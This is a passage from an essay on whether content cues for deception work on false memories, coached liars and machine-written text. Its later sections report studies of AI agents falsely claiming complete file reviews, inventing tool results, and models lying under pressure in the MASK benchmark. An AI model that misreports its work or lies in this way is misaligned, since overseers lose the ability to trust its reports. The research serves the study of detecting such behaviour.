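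The invented accounts allow a direct comparison between false memories and something close to lies. False memories scored lower on CBCA than inventions, at 9.58 against 10.62. The scores would be about the same if CBCA worked equally well against both, and false memories would score higher if sincerity raised the score. The researchers call the difference significant, but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, without having predicted which account would score higher. A two-tailed test gives p = 0.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

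Invented accounts also scored only slightly lower than true ones, so this experiment was a weak test of whether CBCA can detect lies. Students always gave the invented account last, after practising on the others, and had nothing to gain by convincing anyone.

Some individual criteria did separate the three kinds of account. Admissions of memory gaps averaged 1.66 points out of 2 in suggested accounts, 1.20 in true ones and 0.89 in invented ones. Suggested accounts averaged 0.79 for logical structure, while true and invented ones both averaged about 1.7.

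An account that admits many gaps and has little logical structure might therefore indicate a false memory rather than a lie. But the pattern could also have arisen because students struggled to talk for five minutes about a 15-second task they couldn't recall. When students had a full memory of the Slime prank, logical structure hardly differed between true and suggested accounts.

### Why a sincere mistake can look like the truth

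True accounts should meet more of the criteria because experience supplies details that are hard to invent, and because honest speakers don't censor what might sound suspicious. A false memory can weaken both reasons.

Repeated imagining can supply the detail. Each time the Irish participant tried to picture being lost, they could add something, such as a skirt, and later mistake it for something they had seen. They could also add stairs and shops they remembered from real shopping trips. As reality monitoring (RM) theory predicts, the imagined event then becomes harder to distinguish from a perceived one. The same process may explain the results of an earlier study of first-graders, which Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues describe. Six criteria distinguished the children's true accounts from suggested ones in the first interview, but only four did in the fifth.

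The second reason fails because a person with a false memory is honest. They aren't trying to make a story convincing, so they can admit that they have forgotten the end or find it strange that they remember the skirt. In the Slime study, suggested accounts scored higher than true ones for memory gaps and for doubts about one's own testimony. CBCA counts both as signs that an account is true, but here they indicated that the person was sincere.

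### Can observers or the speakers themselves tell?

Untrained observers also do badly. Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?*, showed students videos of people from the 2015 study, each describing a true event and a false one. Observers identified 57% of the false memories in the first experiment and 44% in the second. The rate across all 206 observers was 52%, close to guessing.

The observers then learned that one of the two accounts they had seen was false. In the first experiment, 65% identified it correctly, but in the second only 32% did, which is worse than guessing. These contradictory results make it hard to draw a firm conclusion. The videos showed only eight people, whom Shaw had chosen partly because their true and false accounts were similar in length. The observers had no training in content analysis, so the study is better evidence about jurors than about experts.

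The Irish study supports the same conclusion. When 1,006 mock jurors read extracts from the interviews about getting lost, 70% of those who saw a full false memory believed the event had happened, as did 56% of those whose extract contained no memory. The jurors had no warning that any event might be false, and jurors hearing a witness usually have none either.

People may be able to recognize their own false memories even if observers can't. In 2021, a team led by Aileen Oeberst planted false memories in participants, then told them that memories can come from family stories or photographs and that repeated questioning can create false ones. The rate of false memories fell to roughly what it had been after the first interview.

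Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2026), in *Trained but still tricked*, had less success. They asked 294 people which childhood events on a list had happened to them. Later they told each participant that he or she had confirmed five of these events, although the participant had denied one of them. In that session, 15% believed the denied event had happened and another 3.4% seemed to remember it. The researchers then trained half of the participants to consider where their memories came from. Afterwards, 5.1% of the trained group and 2.9% of the others had a false memory, so there was no sign that the training helped.

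Measurements of brain activity have not solved the problem either. *False memories in forensic psychology* (2024), a review, found that brain studies of false memories for words and details had inconsistent results, and it found no brain study of an entire implanted event.

### Are small differences still useful?

A defender of the criteria can argue that even a small difference could be useful to a court, and true accounts usually scored higher, even when the difference was not significant. In the Irish study, people also rated their true memories as clearer than their false ones (6.1 against 3.2 out of 10), and 85% identified the invented event once they knew there was one.

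How useful the criteria are depends on how complete the false memory is. For full memories of the Slime prank, the 0.8-point difference corresponds to an effect size of about d = 0.2. If half the accounts were true, the best cut-off would classify 54% of them correctly. If an expert called an account credible on that basis, the probability that it was true would rise from 50% to 54%. The sample was small, but even a difference of about 2.2 points, the top of the 95% confidence interval, would allow only about 62% accuracy.

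For partial memories of the recent tasks, the effect was about d = 0.9, which would allow about 67% accuracy. The criteria are therefore more useful when the speaker remembers only fragments, but such a speaker may say that their memory is incomplete, and a careful interviewer could learn as much by asking. The criteria help least with vivid, confident accounts, which are the most likely to persuade a court.

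The Irish ratings suggest that comparing a suspected false memory with the same person's true ones might work better. But those researchers had three events that relatives had described, while an expert seldom has a confirmed memory of a similar event from the same age. Many of the Irish participants' true memories were family stories they had told often, which may have made them unusually vivid.

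### Reconstructing how the statement arose

Experts therefore look beyond the transcript, as statement validity assessment (SVA) requires. If suggestion is possible, they need to find out when the statement began and how it changed. Shaw similarly advises judges never to assume that they can recognise a false memory, and to examine the whole process for contamination (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2020).

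Suppose a nine-year-old girl says she doesn't like visiting her uncle. Her worried mother asks whether he has touched her, and the girl says no. The mother keeps asking for several weeks until the girl says yes. A therapist then asks her to picture what happened, and by the time the police interview her, she can describe the room, the bedcover and what her uncle said.

An expert would put these conversations in order and try to establish several things:

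- What did the girl say before anyone mentioned touching?
- Who introduced each important detail, and what did that person already suspect?
- How often did people repeat a question after she had answered it?
- Did anyone ask her to imagine the event, or praise her for saying more?
- Which parts of the account appeared only after such pressure?

In this history, the accusation first appeared in the mother's question, so suggestion could explain it no matter how vivid the police interview is. If the girl had told a friend about the touching before any adult asked, her mother's questions could not have created the accusation, though they might have changed some details.

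A true account can also grow. In the Irish study, people recalled 75% of their real childhood events in the questionnaire, 82% in the first interview and 87% in the second. A frightened child may also reveal abuse a little at a time. The expert therefore has to check both whether details were added and whether they followed someone else's suggestions.

Bücken and colleagues describe a case in which this history mattered. In 2014, a court convicted a man of sexually assaulting a four-year-old boy, who had accused him after several leading interviews. The boy's testimony was the only evidence linking the man to the crime. A court overturned the conviction in 2019 after another man confessed. If that other man abused the boy, the child may have described a real experience but named the wrong person, which a CBCA score can't reveal.

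Reconstruction works only if the evidence survives. Police may record their interviews, but families rarely record their earlier conversations, and a worried parent may not remember exactly what they asked. The expert may then be unable to rule out suggestion. The statement may still be true, because people also ask leading questions of children who really were abused. Most participants did not form a false memory even in experiments designed to plant one.

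## Do the cues survive coaching, borrowed memories and machine rewriting?

Suggestion can make a false account look like real experience without the speaker knowing. Speakers can also do this on purpose by learning what analysts look for, borrowing from real events or having a language model rewrite their words.

### Telling liars what the analyst wants

In 2000, Vrij and two colleagues told some liars about criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) before they gave their accounts. These liars scored about as high as honest speakers, while uncoached liars scored lower. A 2002 experiment with children, teenagers and adults also found that coaching could raise scores.

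Self-criticism and small memory gaps are easy to add to a statement, and an investigator can't check them. Coaching could also defeat the fantasy test, because a coached witness could tell the made-up story plainly and save the details analysts look for until the accusation.

The accuracy figures for CBCA may not apply to a witness who has read about the method. The audit of field studies, for example, excluded all research on coached speakers.

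Coaching affects the verifiability approach (VA) differently. When Nahari, Vrij and Fisher gave some interviewees the information protocol in 2014, honest people added checkable details and liars did not, so the method worked better when liars knew about it.

### Borrowing from other people

In a 1999 thesis from Giessen, Germany, Schubert asked 25 people aged 20 to 25 to describe one driving exam they had taken and one they had not. They had 15 minutes to prepare. Only 32% said they had freely invented the false exam. The rest said they had borrowed from friends, relatives, acquaintances or the media.

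The false exam accounts scored much lower than the real ones despite the borrowing, averaging 8.9 points against 16.3 on seven CBCA criteria (g = 1.21). The real accounts were also longer, but that explains only part of the gap, since they still scored higher per 100 words (about 2.8 points against 2.0). A single rater scored every account, so agreement between raters is unknown.

Someone who hears about a friend's exam learns the main events but few of the small details the friend saw and felt. Liars who borrow from their own past have such details too.

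### Lies inside true stories

Verigin (2019), in *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements*, distinguishes two ways to embed a lie in a truthful account. An arsonist can describe a real visit to the gym and lie only about which day it happened. A burglar can describe his day truthfully but replace the two hours of the burglary with an invented activity. Verigin studied the second kind.

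Such mixtures seem to be common. In two earlier studies that Verigin cites, 67% and 86% of liars based their false account on something they had experienced. In Verigin's own survey of 194 people, those who considered themselves good liars named embedding as their most common strategy.

An embedded lie might stand out if it contained less detail than the truth around it. To test whether liars prevent this, Verigin had 144 students do both, one or neither of two errands on a university campus. The errands were to photograph a café for a flyer and to wait at a bus stop for a fictitious woman called Michelle. All the students then had to describe both errands as if they had done them.

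The table shows the average number of sensory, place and time details. The figures for true accounts were calculated from the published averages.

| Account | When told first | When told second |
|---|---|---|
| True, alongside another true account | 36.9 | 35.2 |
| True, alongside a false account | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| False, alongside a true account | 33.0 | 30.1 |
| False, alongside another false account | 25.4 | 21.6 |

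Students who only told the truth gave 11 to 14 more details per errand than students who only lied. Among students who did one errand and invented the other, the gap was about 1.5 details for the errand they described first and about 4 for the second. An analyst counting details would have found it much harder to pick out the false errand in these mixed statements.

Verigin suggests that liars add detail to a lie so that it matches the truth told alongside it. They may also have had better material, because a student who had just walked across campus to the café could reuse parts of that walk in a lie about the bus stop. The comparison of lies told alongside truths with lies told alongside other lies was exploratory, and the main analysis did not show that an accompanying truth affects lies more than it affects other truths. The result therefore needed a planned test.

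In that test, 111 people imagined that they were suspects in a burglary and gave an alibi for a whole day. One group told the truth, another lied only about the period from one to three in the afternoon, and a third was told to make up the whole day. Accounts of the false two hours contained about as much detail whether the rest of the day was true or invented, and they did not differ reliably in checkable details, clarity and plausibility, or complications. Lies within an otherwise true day still differed from true accounts of the same two hours in detail and quality.

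Verigin concludes that methods based on these cues may be robust against embedding. This is encouraging, but the planned test was not entirely clean. People in the third group rated the rest of their day at 3.3 out of 10 for truthfulness, so their "complete" fabrications also contained some truth. The surrounding truth may also have been less useful to liars than in the campus study, since remembering a real breakfast gives someone little material for making up an afternoon.

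Comparing the critical part of a statement with the rest did not help either. When 148 people read alibis in which the account of two critical hours was either true or false, those told to use the rest of the day as a baseline judged no more accurately than the others. This is a reason to be cautious about comparing parts of the same statement, as experts did in the Kachelmann case, although these readers were not experts.

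### When most of the statement is true

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, studied smaller lies in many more people. Their 1,042 participants wrote a true account of something from the past two years, such as a car accident or a job interview. They also wrote a version with lies that would benefit them, and marked the false parts.

One woman was driving with her mother and her dog when another car hit them. In the version meant to increase her compensation, the mother badly hurt her leg while shielding the dog with her body. A CBCA analyst could count this as both an unusual detail and a description of an interaction, and most of the story around it is true.

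On average, the false parts made up about a third of a deceptive text. People said that 46% of these lies drew directly or indirectly on their own past and 34% came from imagination. Most of the others came from someone else's experience.

The researchers used software to count words and names related to reality monitoring (RM) and VA. Across the whole collection, none of these measures separated the true accounts from those with embedded lies. The deceptive texts were slightly longer, perhaps because the task encouraged people to add things.

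For particular events, the RM score did differ, but not in a consistent direction:

| Event | Purpose of the lie | Higher RM score in | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on an exam | Hide the cheating | True accounts | 0.52 |
| Being in a car accident | Claim more damage | Deceptive accounts | 0.50 |
| Getting a speeding fine | Pretend someone else was driving | Deceptive accounts | 0.62 |
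| Causing a car accident | Shift the blame | Deceptive accounts | 1.48 |

The last figure comes from only 15 people, so its size means little. But the reversals make sense if a score depends on what the liar is trying to achieve. Someone exaggerating the damage from a crash has to describe more damage, while someone hiding that they cheated has to leave something out.

Embedding lies in a true account would weaken the cues even if the false passages looked like ordinary inventions. The pooled effect for RM is d = 0.54 when whole accounts are true or imagined. If 32% of a text is invented, the expected difference for the whole text falls to roughly 0.32 × 0.54 = 0.17. A study with more than a thousand pairs of texts would probably have detected a difference that size, so dilution is unlikely to be the full explanation. Either the lies resembled the truth, or the software missed differences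 that trained coders would have noticed. Software can detect a time or a place name, for example, but it can't determine whether the place had a security camera.

Loconte and Kleinberg's result is therefore stronger evidence against automatic scoring than against a careful analyst.

### What a language model changes

Speakers who are coached or borrow a memory still choose their own words. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model chooses them instead. They asked people and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite short stories from Hippocorpus, the collection of recalled and imagined events, so that a true story seemed false or a false one seemed true without its meaning changing. Both had up to ten attempts, with feedback from an automatic classifier.

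The final comparison covered 223 rewrites by people and 278 by the model. The RM score was the percentage of words about the senses, space, movement, time and emotion, minus the percentage about thinking. The table shows the average change from the original story, in percentage points.

| | False story made to seem true | True story made to seem false |
|---|---|---|
| RM score, people | +0.81 | −2.96 |
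| RM score, language model | +2.26 | +2.57 |
| Thinking words, people | −0.91 | +1.93 |
| Thinking words, language model | −1.36 | −2.32 |

People moved the score up or down to suit the task, as RM theory predicts. They changed it more when making a true story seem false, perhaps because it is easier to remove details than to add them without changing the meaning. The researchers think people already had a workable idea of how lies sound, although the feedback may have helped them too.

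The model raised the score whichever way it was supposed to go. This doesn't mean that its versions had more of the detail that experience should leave behind. Averaged over both tasks, words about the senses rose by 0.59 points, but words about space, movement and time fell by 2.05. Thinking words fell by 1.77, which counts as a gain. Since the total rose by 2.39, the change in emotion words must have been:

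2.39 − 0.59 + 2.05 − 1.77 = 2.08

The score therefore rose mainly because the model added references to feelings and removed references to thinking. Neither is a dependable sign of experience in the pooled RM research. Time information is the most dependable sign, and the model's versions contained fewer times and dates. Their words were also less concrete.

One invented story describes breakfast with a niece. In the original, the narrator "picked her up around 9am". A person's rewrite kept the time, but the model's dropped it and added that the two were "savoring the treat" and creating "lasting memories".

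The model kept some distinctive details. In another story, a mourner at a memorial service looks for the flowers he sent, to make sure they were worth the money. The model kept this odd and slightly unflattering detail but made "Damn, I will miss him a lot" more formal. An analyst reading for CBCA criteria might lose fewer useful cues than a program counting words, but Pfründer and colleagues did not score the stories with CBCA.

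Other people judged whether each rewrite followed realistically from a summary of the original, and the model's versions did as well as the originals. But the summaries were only about three sentences long, so a rewrite could leave out a time or date an investigator needed and still pass this check.

These numbers come from one model, one classifier and one collection of stories. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models may edit differently or be better at following the instruction to sound deceptive. Asking a model to correct the spelling might also change a story much less than asking it to make the story seem true.

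### Reading an edited statement

Suppose an honest person writes an insurance claim in their second language and asks a language model to improve it. An analyst who scores the result is partly scoring the model's style. If the model drops the time of the accident, the claimant also loses a detail that could have helped prove the claim.

In the experiment, the RM score rose by similar amounts for true and false stories. If a model edited every claim this way, the average gap between honest and false claims might remain. If only some people use a model, the comparison becomes misleading, because an edited lie can outscore an unedited honest statement. An analyst can't correct for this by subtracting the average increase of 2.4 points, because the effect on any one text may be quite different.

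Editing could also remove CBCA criteria. A model asked to tidy the bakery worker's statement would probably move the mention of the knife to its proper place and delete her correction. A liar could ask a model to add corrections and memory gaps, which would make coaching available to anyone with a chatbot.

Analysts should therefore ask how a written statement was produced and request the first draft. If the draft is gone, they can record an interview and work from the claimant's own words. The edited version can still supply leads, but the claimant should confirm each detail before anyone treats it as part of their account.

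## Do the cues mean anything when the author experienced nothing?

When a model edits an insurance claim, there is still a claimant who either had the accident or didn't, but machine-written text often has no such person behind it. A language model asked to review a seaside guesthouse may write that the shower took five minutes to run warm and that the owner's dog slept on the stairs. An analyst using criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) could count the shower as an unexpected complication and the dog as a superfluous detail, even though the model never stayed there.

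### The argument from absent experience

The content cues presuppose an author who could have been present. That gives a simple argument against using them on machine text:

1. The cues are evidence because an event shapes what a person perceives, perception shapes the memory, and memory shapes the account.
2. A language model was not at the event, so it has no perception or memory of it.
3. It writes true and false accounts by the same process, continuing a text in a way that suits the request and resembles what it learned in training.
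4. A false account is therefore as likely as a true one to be rich in detail, so detail cannot show which is true.

The diagnosticity ratio of detail would then be 1, so a vivid review would leave a reader's odds unchanged.

Reality monitoring (RM) treats lies as accounts of things the author did not experience. It therefore classes everything a model writes about its own travels as a lie, even if the guesthouse it describes does have a slow shower and a dog.

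Even a person's sincere account may not match the event, since a false memory can include a navy skirt that nobody wore. Detail might also accompany accuracy for reasons other than memory. A model may have learned from thousands of pages about a famous hotel and none about a guesthouse, so it could describe the hotel both more fully and more correctly. Detail would then be weak evidence of accuracy, but only because other people had written a lot about the hotel.

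Those other people also complicate the claim that the event never reached the model. If past guests complained online about the shower, the model's sentence may derive from a real guest's cold shower. The students in Giessen who invented a driving exam similarly borrowed details from friends. A model can blend far more sources, so the shower may come from one hotel and the dog from another. If a user supplies notes from a real stay, the usual chain from event to statement is intact, but it runs through the user's memory.

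The claim about a single process is the weakest. People also tell truths and lies with the same brain, but that doesn't mean the two must sound the same. The cues could help only if something inside the model differs between the two cases and that difference affects the wording. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to look for one such difference, called "computational reality monitoring". The method compares a model's internal states when it answers with and without a supplied document, to detect whether the document was part of its training. If it was, the model could be answering from training even when it has the document. But this method needs access to the model's internals, and an analyst usually has only the text.

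By this argument, the reason for trusting the cues in human statements doesn't apply to text written by a model. There could still be another reason to trust them, and how much the argument matters depends on what the model is writing about.

### Four kinds of machine statement

| Kind of statement | Example | What could lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the world | "The guesthouse has nine rooms" | Other people's texts, from training or from a document in the conversation |
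| Experience claim | "I slept well there" | No stay by the model, though perhaps one by the user |
| Action report | "I read all forty files" | Something the model did, and often a record of it |
| Report of an inner state | "I'm fairly sure" | Some internal state, which the words may or may not reflect |

An author can make a claim about the world without having witnessed what it describes, so memory cues are the wrong test for such claims, whether the author is a person or a model. For example, people state the number of rooms in a hotel without having counted them, and a listener checks the number instead of asking how vividly they put it.

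Reports of inner states are harder to interpret. Something happens inside a model while it produces an answer, but "I'm fairly sure" could come from that process or from the way people usually write. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises researchers for describing models as having beliefs and goals when their findings don't support it. It calls models "role play machines", because a prompt can give them many different identities. If a user asks a model to play a nervous job applicant, its output will include claims of nervousness.

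That leaves experience claims, to which the argument applies most directly, and action reports, where it is least secure.

### Is a machine-written review a deception?

Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson argue in a 2023 preprint, *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, that machine text is "inherently deceptive" when it communicates personal experiences typical of humans. In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) give the example of a ChatGPT hotel review whose narrator found the bed comfortable and "slept like a baby every night". They call this inherent deception because the system writes as if it had an experience it cannot have. People who invent a hotel stay, by contrast, deceive intentionally.

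The obvious objection is that deception needs intent. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on false output from AI systems, contrasts human misinformation, which research usually traces to biased thinking or attempts to deceive, with a model's false output, which is not rooted in belief, persuasion or manipulation. If a model describes a night's sleep but has no belief about it, the description isn't a lie by the definition used for human testimony.

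The intent behind a review makes no difference to a traveller who books a bad room because of it, but it matters for deciding who did the deceiving. Giorgi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a positive, 120-word review of a named Chicago hotel. For *MAiDE-up*, a collection that includes 10,000 machine-written reviews, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was a well-travelled tourist writing about hotels it had stayed in. The model followed its instructions, and the researchers knew that nobody had stayed anywhere, so the reviews deceived no one when they were written. If somebody posts one as a guest's opinion, that person intends to deceive, and the review is then deceptive in the ordinary sense, with no need for "inherently".

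Markowitz and colleagues seem to have moved in this direction. According to Stanford's list of papers in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology*, the published title contrasts "inherently false" AI communication with "intentionally false" human communication. "False" is the better word because it concerns only whether the sentence fits the facts. But it is still too broad, because "I slept like a baby" is true if a guest who slept well gives a model her notes and posts the result under her own name.

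Whether researchers call machine text deceptive also affects what their experiments can show. Giorgi and colleagues compared truthful human reviews, deceptive human reviews and ChatGPT reviews. They labelled all the ChatGPT reviews deceptive and included no truthful machine reviews, since in their view none could exist. A program that separates ChatGPT's reviews from those of honest guests may therefore have learned how ChatGPT writes, and its success is little evidence of how deceptive writing differs from truthful writing.

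### When the model has done something

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, come closest to being witnesses. They open files, run programs and then report what they did. Some also store events, and their builders call this "episodic memory", a term borrowed from psychology. *Mem-α* (2025) includes instructions to check such a memory for events, when they happened and their context, which is close to a list of RM criteria.

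Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested whether an agent's report depends on what it has done (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit, and counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

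So the claim to have read everything depended very little on how much the agent had read, but other parts of the report depended on it heavily. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines but only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Reading those lines therefore made a correct report about 46 times as likely.

This is the best counterexample to the argument that the cues mean nothing when the author experienced nothing, because something that happened to the agent clearly shaped its account. But the figure concerns correct details, and the researchers knew which defects were real. An agent could describe a nonexistent defect just as specifically. A reader would have to open the file to tell the two apart, and would then be relying on the file rather than the agent's wording. The team also designed long,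 scattered tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates won't apply to all agent work.

Some false action reports resemble a story made up from general knowledge. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 faulty runs in which commercial models had not used a tool. In 462 of them, the model wrote its next action and its final answer together. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the action could happen, so the answer gave a predicted result. The surrounding software was partly responsible, since one model called tools in 61% of runs under this setup and in 93.5% under another.

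The contents of the record also matter. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents report a failure honestly when they receive a message that the tool has failed, but mostly invent values when they would have to infer the failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) warns, however, that agents can falsely claim success even after a visible failure, such as by saying "the tests pass" after the program that runs the tests has crashed.

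A conversation can also contain a record of what a model did without the model reliably remembering it. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) put Johnson and Raye's question to six open models. Each model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up, and then had to identify which it had done. When the question came straight afterwards, the models recognised all of their own words. When it came after a block of ten or twenty pairs, without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the words they had copied but only 38% of their own.

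The researchers think this fits Johnson and Raye's theory that perceived things leave richer traces than imagined ones. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "copied" whatever the source. Their average accuracy was only about 57%, and most could barely tell the two sources apart, though Llama 3.3 did much better.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. After the delay, they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and the ratings differed greatly between models. This is early evidence that models report their inner states poorly, although all six are small or old by current standards.

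Even if an agent had a perfect record of its work, detail in its report would not mean what it does in a person's statement. A second model that had done none of the work could write the same report from the log, with the same file names and times. It would have everything in the log, whereas a colleague who only hears about a robbery misses most of what the victim saw. Detail can therefore show at most that the author had access to the log, and the log is better evidence than any report based on it.

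### Cues from memory and cues from strategy

Some cues depend on what liars are trying to achieve rather than on memory, and a model can produce those without having experienced anything.

| Cue | Why it should differ between honest people and liars | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sights, sounds, places and times | Perception leaves them in memory | A record of the event |
| Unexpected complications | Real events go wrong in ways that general knowledge doesn't supply | A record of the event |
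| Admitted gaps | Honest people have forgotten things and admit it, while liars hide gaps | A record with something missing, and a reason to hide it |
| Few checkable details | Liars fear that someone will check | A goal, and some model of who might check |
| Excuses for saying little | Liars want to stop without seeming evasive | A goal, and some model of what sounds evasive |

Admitted gaps belong partly to both groups. An honest person can admit a gap only if they have forgotten something, so the cue depends on memory, but Köhnken explains its absence in lies as a strategic choice by the liar.

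The goal can come from the prompt. If a user asks a model to get a false expense claim for a dinner past an auditor, the model might leave out the restaurant's name because the auditor could phone it. This requires some representation of what auditors do, which a model could get from text, but no experience of a dinner. If the prompt doesn't mention a check, the model may have no reason to avoid names and dates, and could invent them freely.

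Training could also produce such behaviour without anyone asking for it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders reward reports that look successful, a model may learn to leave out anything that lowers its score, including the admission that it skipped some files. They note that OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims its o3 model made about its own actions. Smyth's team did not test whether such grading caused the overclaiming in their experiment. But only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews disclosed the gap, which looks like what Köhnken described in human liars.

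The author's lack of experience therefore doesn't rule out the verifiability approach (VA), at least in principle. Experiments are needed to test whether a model behaves as if it expected a check and cared about the result.

### Could a model write like a liar anyway?

One reply to the argument is that models could learn the cues from human text. If human lies describe fewer sights and sounds, a model trained on them may also describe fewer when it plays a liar. The model would then produce the cues as a learned style, even though it has no memory of the events.

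But such a style would depend on the role the model is playing rather than on whether the account is true. A model can play an honest witness to a robbery that never happened, and should then produce the corrections and odd details of an honest witness. Its training data also includes novels, which describe invented scenes in detail without any intent to deceive. In the rewriting experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, Llama 3.3 raised the RM score of true stories that it was supposed to make sound false, so its imitation of lying differed from how people lie.

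Another reply is that a model may represent a statement as false and write it differently for that reason. To investigate this, researchers can record the model's elicited belief, which is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to answer falsely. They can then compare text that agrees with that answer to text that contradicts it. A consistent difference in wording would be a usable cue even though neither text comes from experience. But the cue need not resemble any human one, and it might be specific to one model and disappear in the next version.

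This approach works much better for claims about the world than for claims about experience. If the model's elicited belief is that it has never stayed in a hotel, that belief contradicts an accurate review as much as an inaccurate one, so it can't help a reader work out which guesthouse has the slow shower.

### People writing about things they never witnessed

People can also write sincerely or insincerely about something they never experienced, which provides a useful comparison. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write short persuasive arguments about factual questions, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps. They counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't believe it. By this definition, someone who thinks the humps hold water but argues that they hold fat is being deceptive, even though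 fat is the right answer.

The team built three collections. For the first, with 1,031 German texts, people argued for an assigned statement and reported their own belief afterwards. Arguing for something can change what a person believes, so the team altered the procedure for a second German collection (968 texts) and an English one (804). People first chose which of ten statements they believed most strongly, confirmed their choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite. The team promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told the writers their texts would appear in a public forum.

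The team measured many features that earlier research had linked to lying, including references to the senses, time and place, self-references, hedging and sentence length. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. Language models and other programs used to classify the texts did about as well as guessing.

This seems to be what the argument from absent experience predicts. Neither version of the camel argument draws on a memory of an event, so memory cues can't distinguish them. Strategy cues could do little to distinguish them either, because the writers wanted to convince the same audience and earn the same bonus both times. Velutharambath and colleagues similarly suggest that honest and dishonest authors use the same techniques in persuasive writing, which hides the difference between them.

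Their comparison with older collections shows that a lack of experience can't fully explain their result. Two of the collections contained opinions on topics such as abortion and euthanasia, where the writers also had no event to remember, yet some features correlated weakly with deception. On one of these two, trained programs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a measure where guessing gives about 0.5. But the useful features changed from one collection to another. Higher scores for "authentic" language went with honesty in the opinions and with deception in accounts of people's plans for the coming week. The researchers suspect that the programs had learned quirks of how each collection was made.

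The camel study also doesn't rule out weak cues. Testing many features at once requires a stricter threshold for each, to limit false positives. With 100 features and the 804 English texts, a correlation would need to reach about 3.48/√804 = 0.12 to count as significant, or roughly d = 0.25. The study could easily have missed a cue with d = 0.10, the median effect in the 2003 review of deception research. The features came from word lists and other software, so trained coders might have noticed something else. The writers also had very little to lose.

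A model that argues first for and then against its elicited belief is in much the same position as these writers, because neither text is based on an event. If software can find no trace in what these people write, human psychology gives little reason to expect one in the model's text, and any trace there would have to come from the model's training.

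## What have tests of content cues on machine text found?

Testing content cues on machine text requires true statements, honest errors and lies from the same model, labeled without using the cues. If the truths come from people and the lies from a model, a program may learn only to tell people from models. Without honest errors, researchers can't tell whether a cue is linked to lying or just to being wrong. Most published studies don't meet all of these requirements.

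### Labelling a machine's lies

Suppose a hotel pool closes at eight and a guest asks the hotel's chatbot about the closing time. To label the reply, a researcher needs both the actual closing time and the chatbot's elicited belief, which is its answer to a neutral question.

| Elicited belief | Reply to the guest | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight | Eight | Honest and accurate |
| Nine | Nine | Honest error |
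| Eight | Nine | Lie |
| Nine | Eight | Lie that happens to be true |

Someone who checked only whether the reply matched the real closing time would mistake the honest error for a lie and miss the lie that happened to be accurate.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, applied this idea to 1,500 factual claims. For each claim, they wrote a prompt that gives a model a reason to misstate it, for example in a press statement. They also asked the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. A second model identified the answer each reply gave, and a program compared the answers. If the tested model's neutral answers disagreed, they recorded that it had no belief and did not count its reply to the first prompt as a lie.

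The published lie rates, for models that are now old, range from 27% of the examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The labels matter because a test that counted every false answer as a lie would have combined these two trends.

The automatic labels are imperfect, matching Ren and colleagues' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. If every disagreement were a lie labelled as honest or an honest answer labelled as a lie, with equal numbers of each, a real difference of d = 0.5 between lies and truths would shrink to about (1 − 2 × 0.136) × 0.5 = 0.36.

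Some errors also look like lies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that a model makes however the question is worded from errors that it makes even though it can answer an equivalent question correctly. If the wording of a pressure prompt causes this second kind of error, the model will answer the neutral prompt correctly and the pressure prompt incorrectly, although it had no reason to mislead anyone.

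Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), when they labelled about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. In some of their tests, a user hinted at a wrong answer to see whether the model would agree. The hint sometimes changed the answer at random, in either direction, but they originally counted every change towards the user's view as dishonest. They then had GPT-5 review the labels with all the background information, and about a quarter changed.

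Role-play also makes it harder to decide what counts as a lie, since a model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count this as a lie if the model consistently says the opposite as an ordinary assistant, because the reader receives the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. They also dropped every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their 8,916 responses contain no honest errors.

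EleutherAI, a research group, points out that if a lie is defined only by what the model believes, a reply that deceives nobody can count as a lie. One reply in Liars' Bench, a large collection of model lies, states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer, and then puts Ankara in Luxembourg. A few replies like this would make lies look very easy to spot from their wording.

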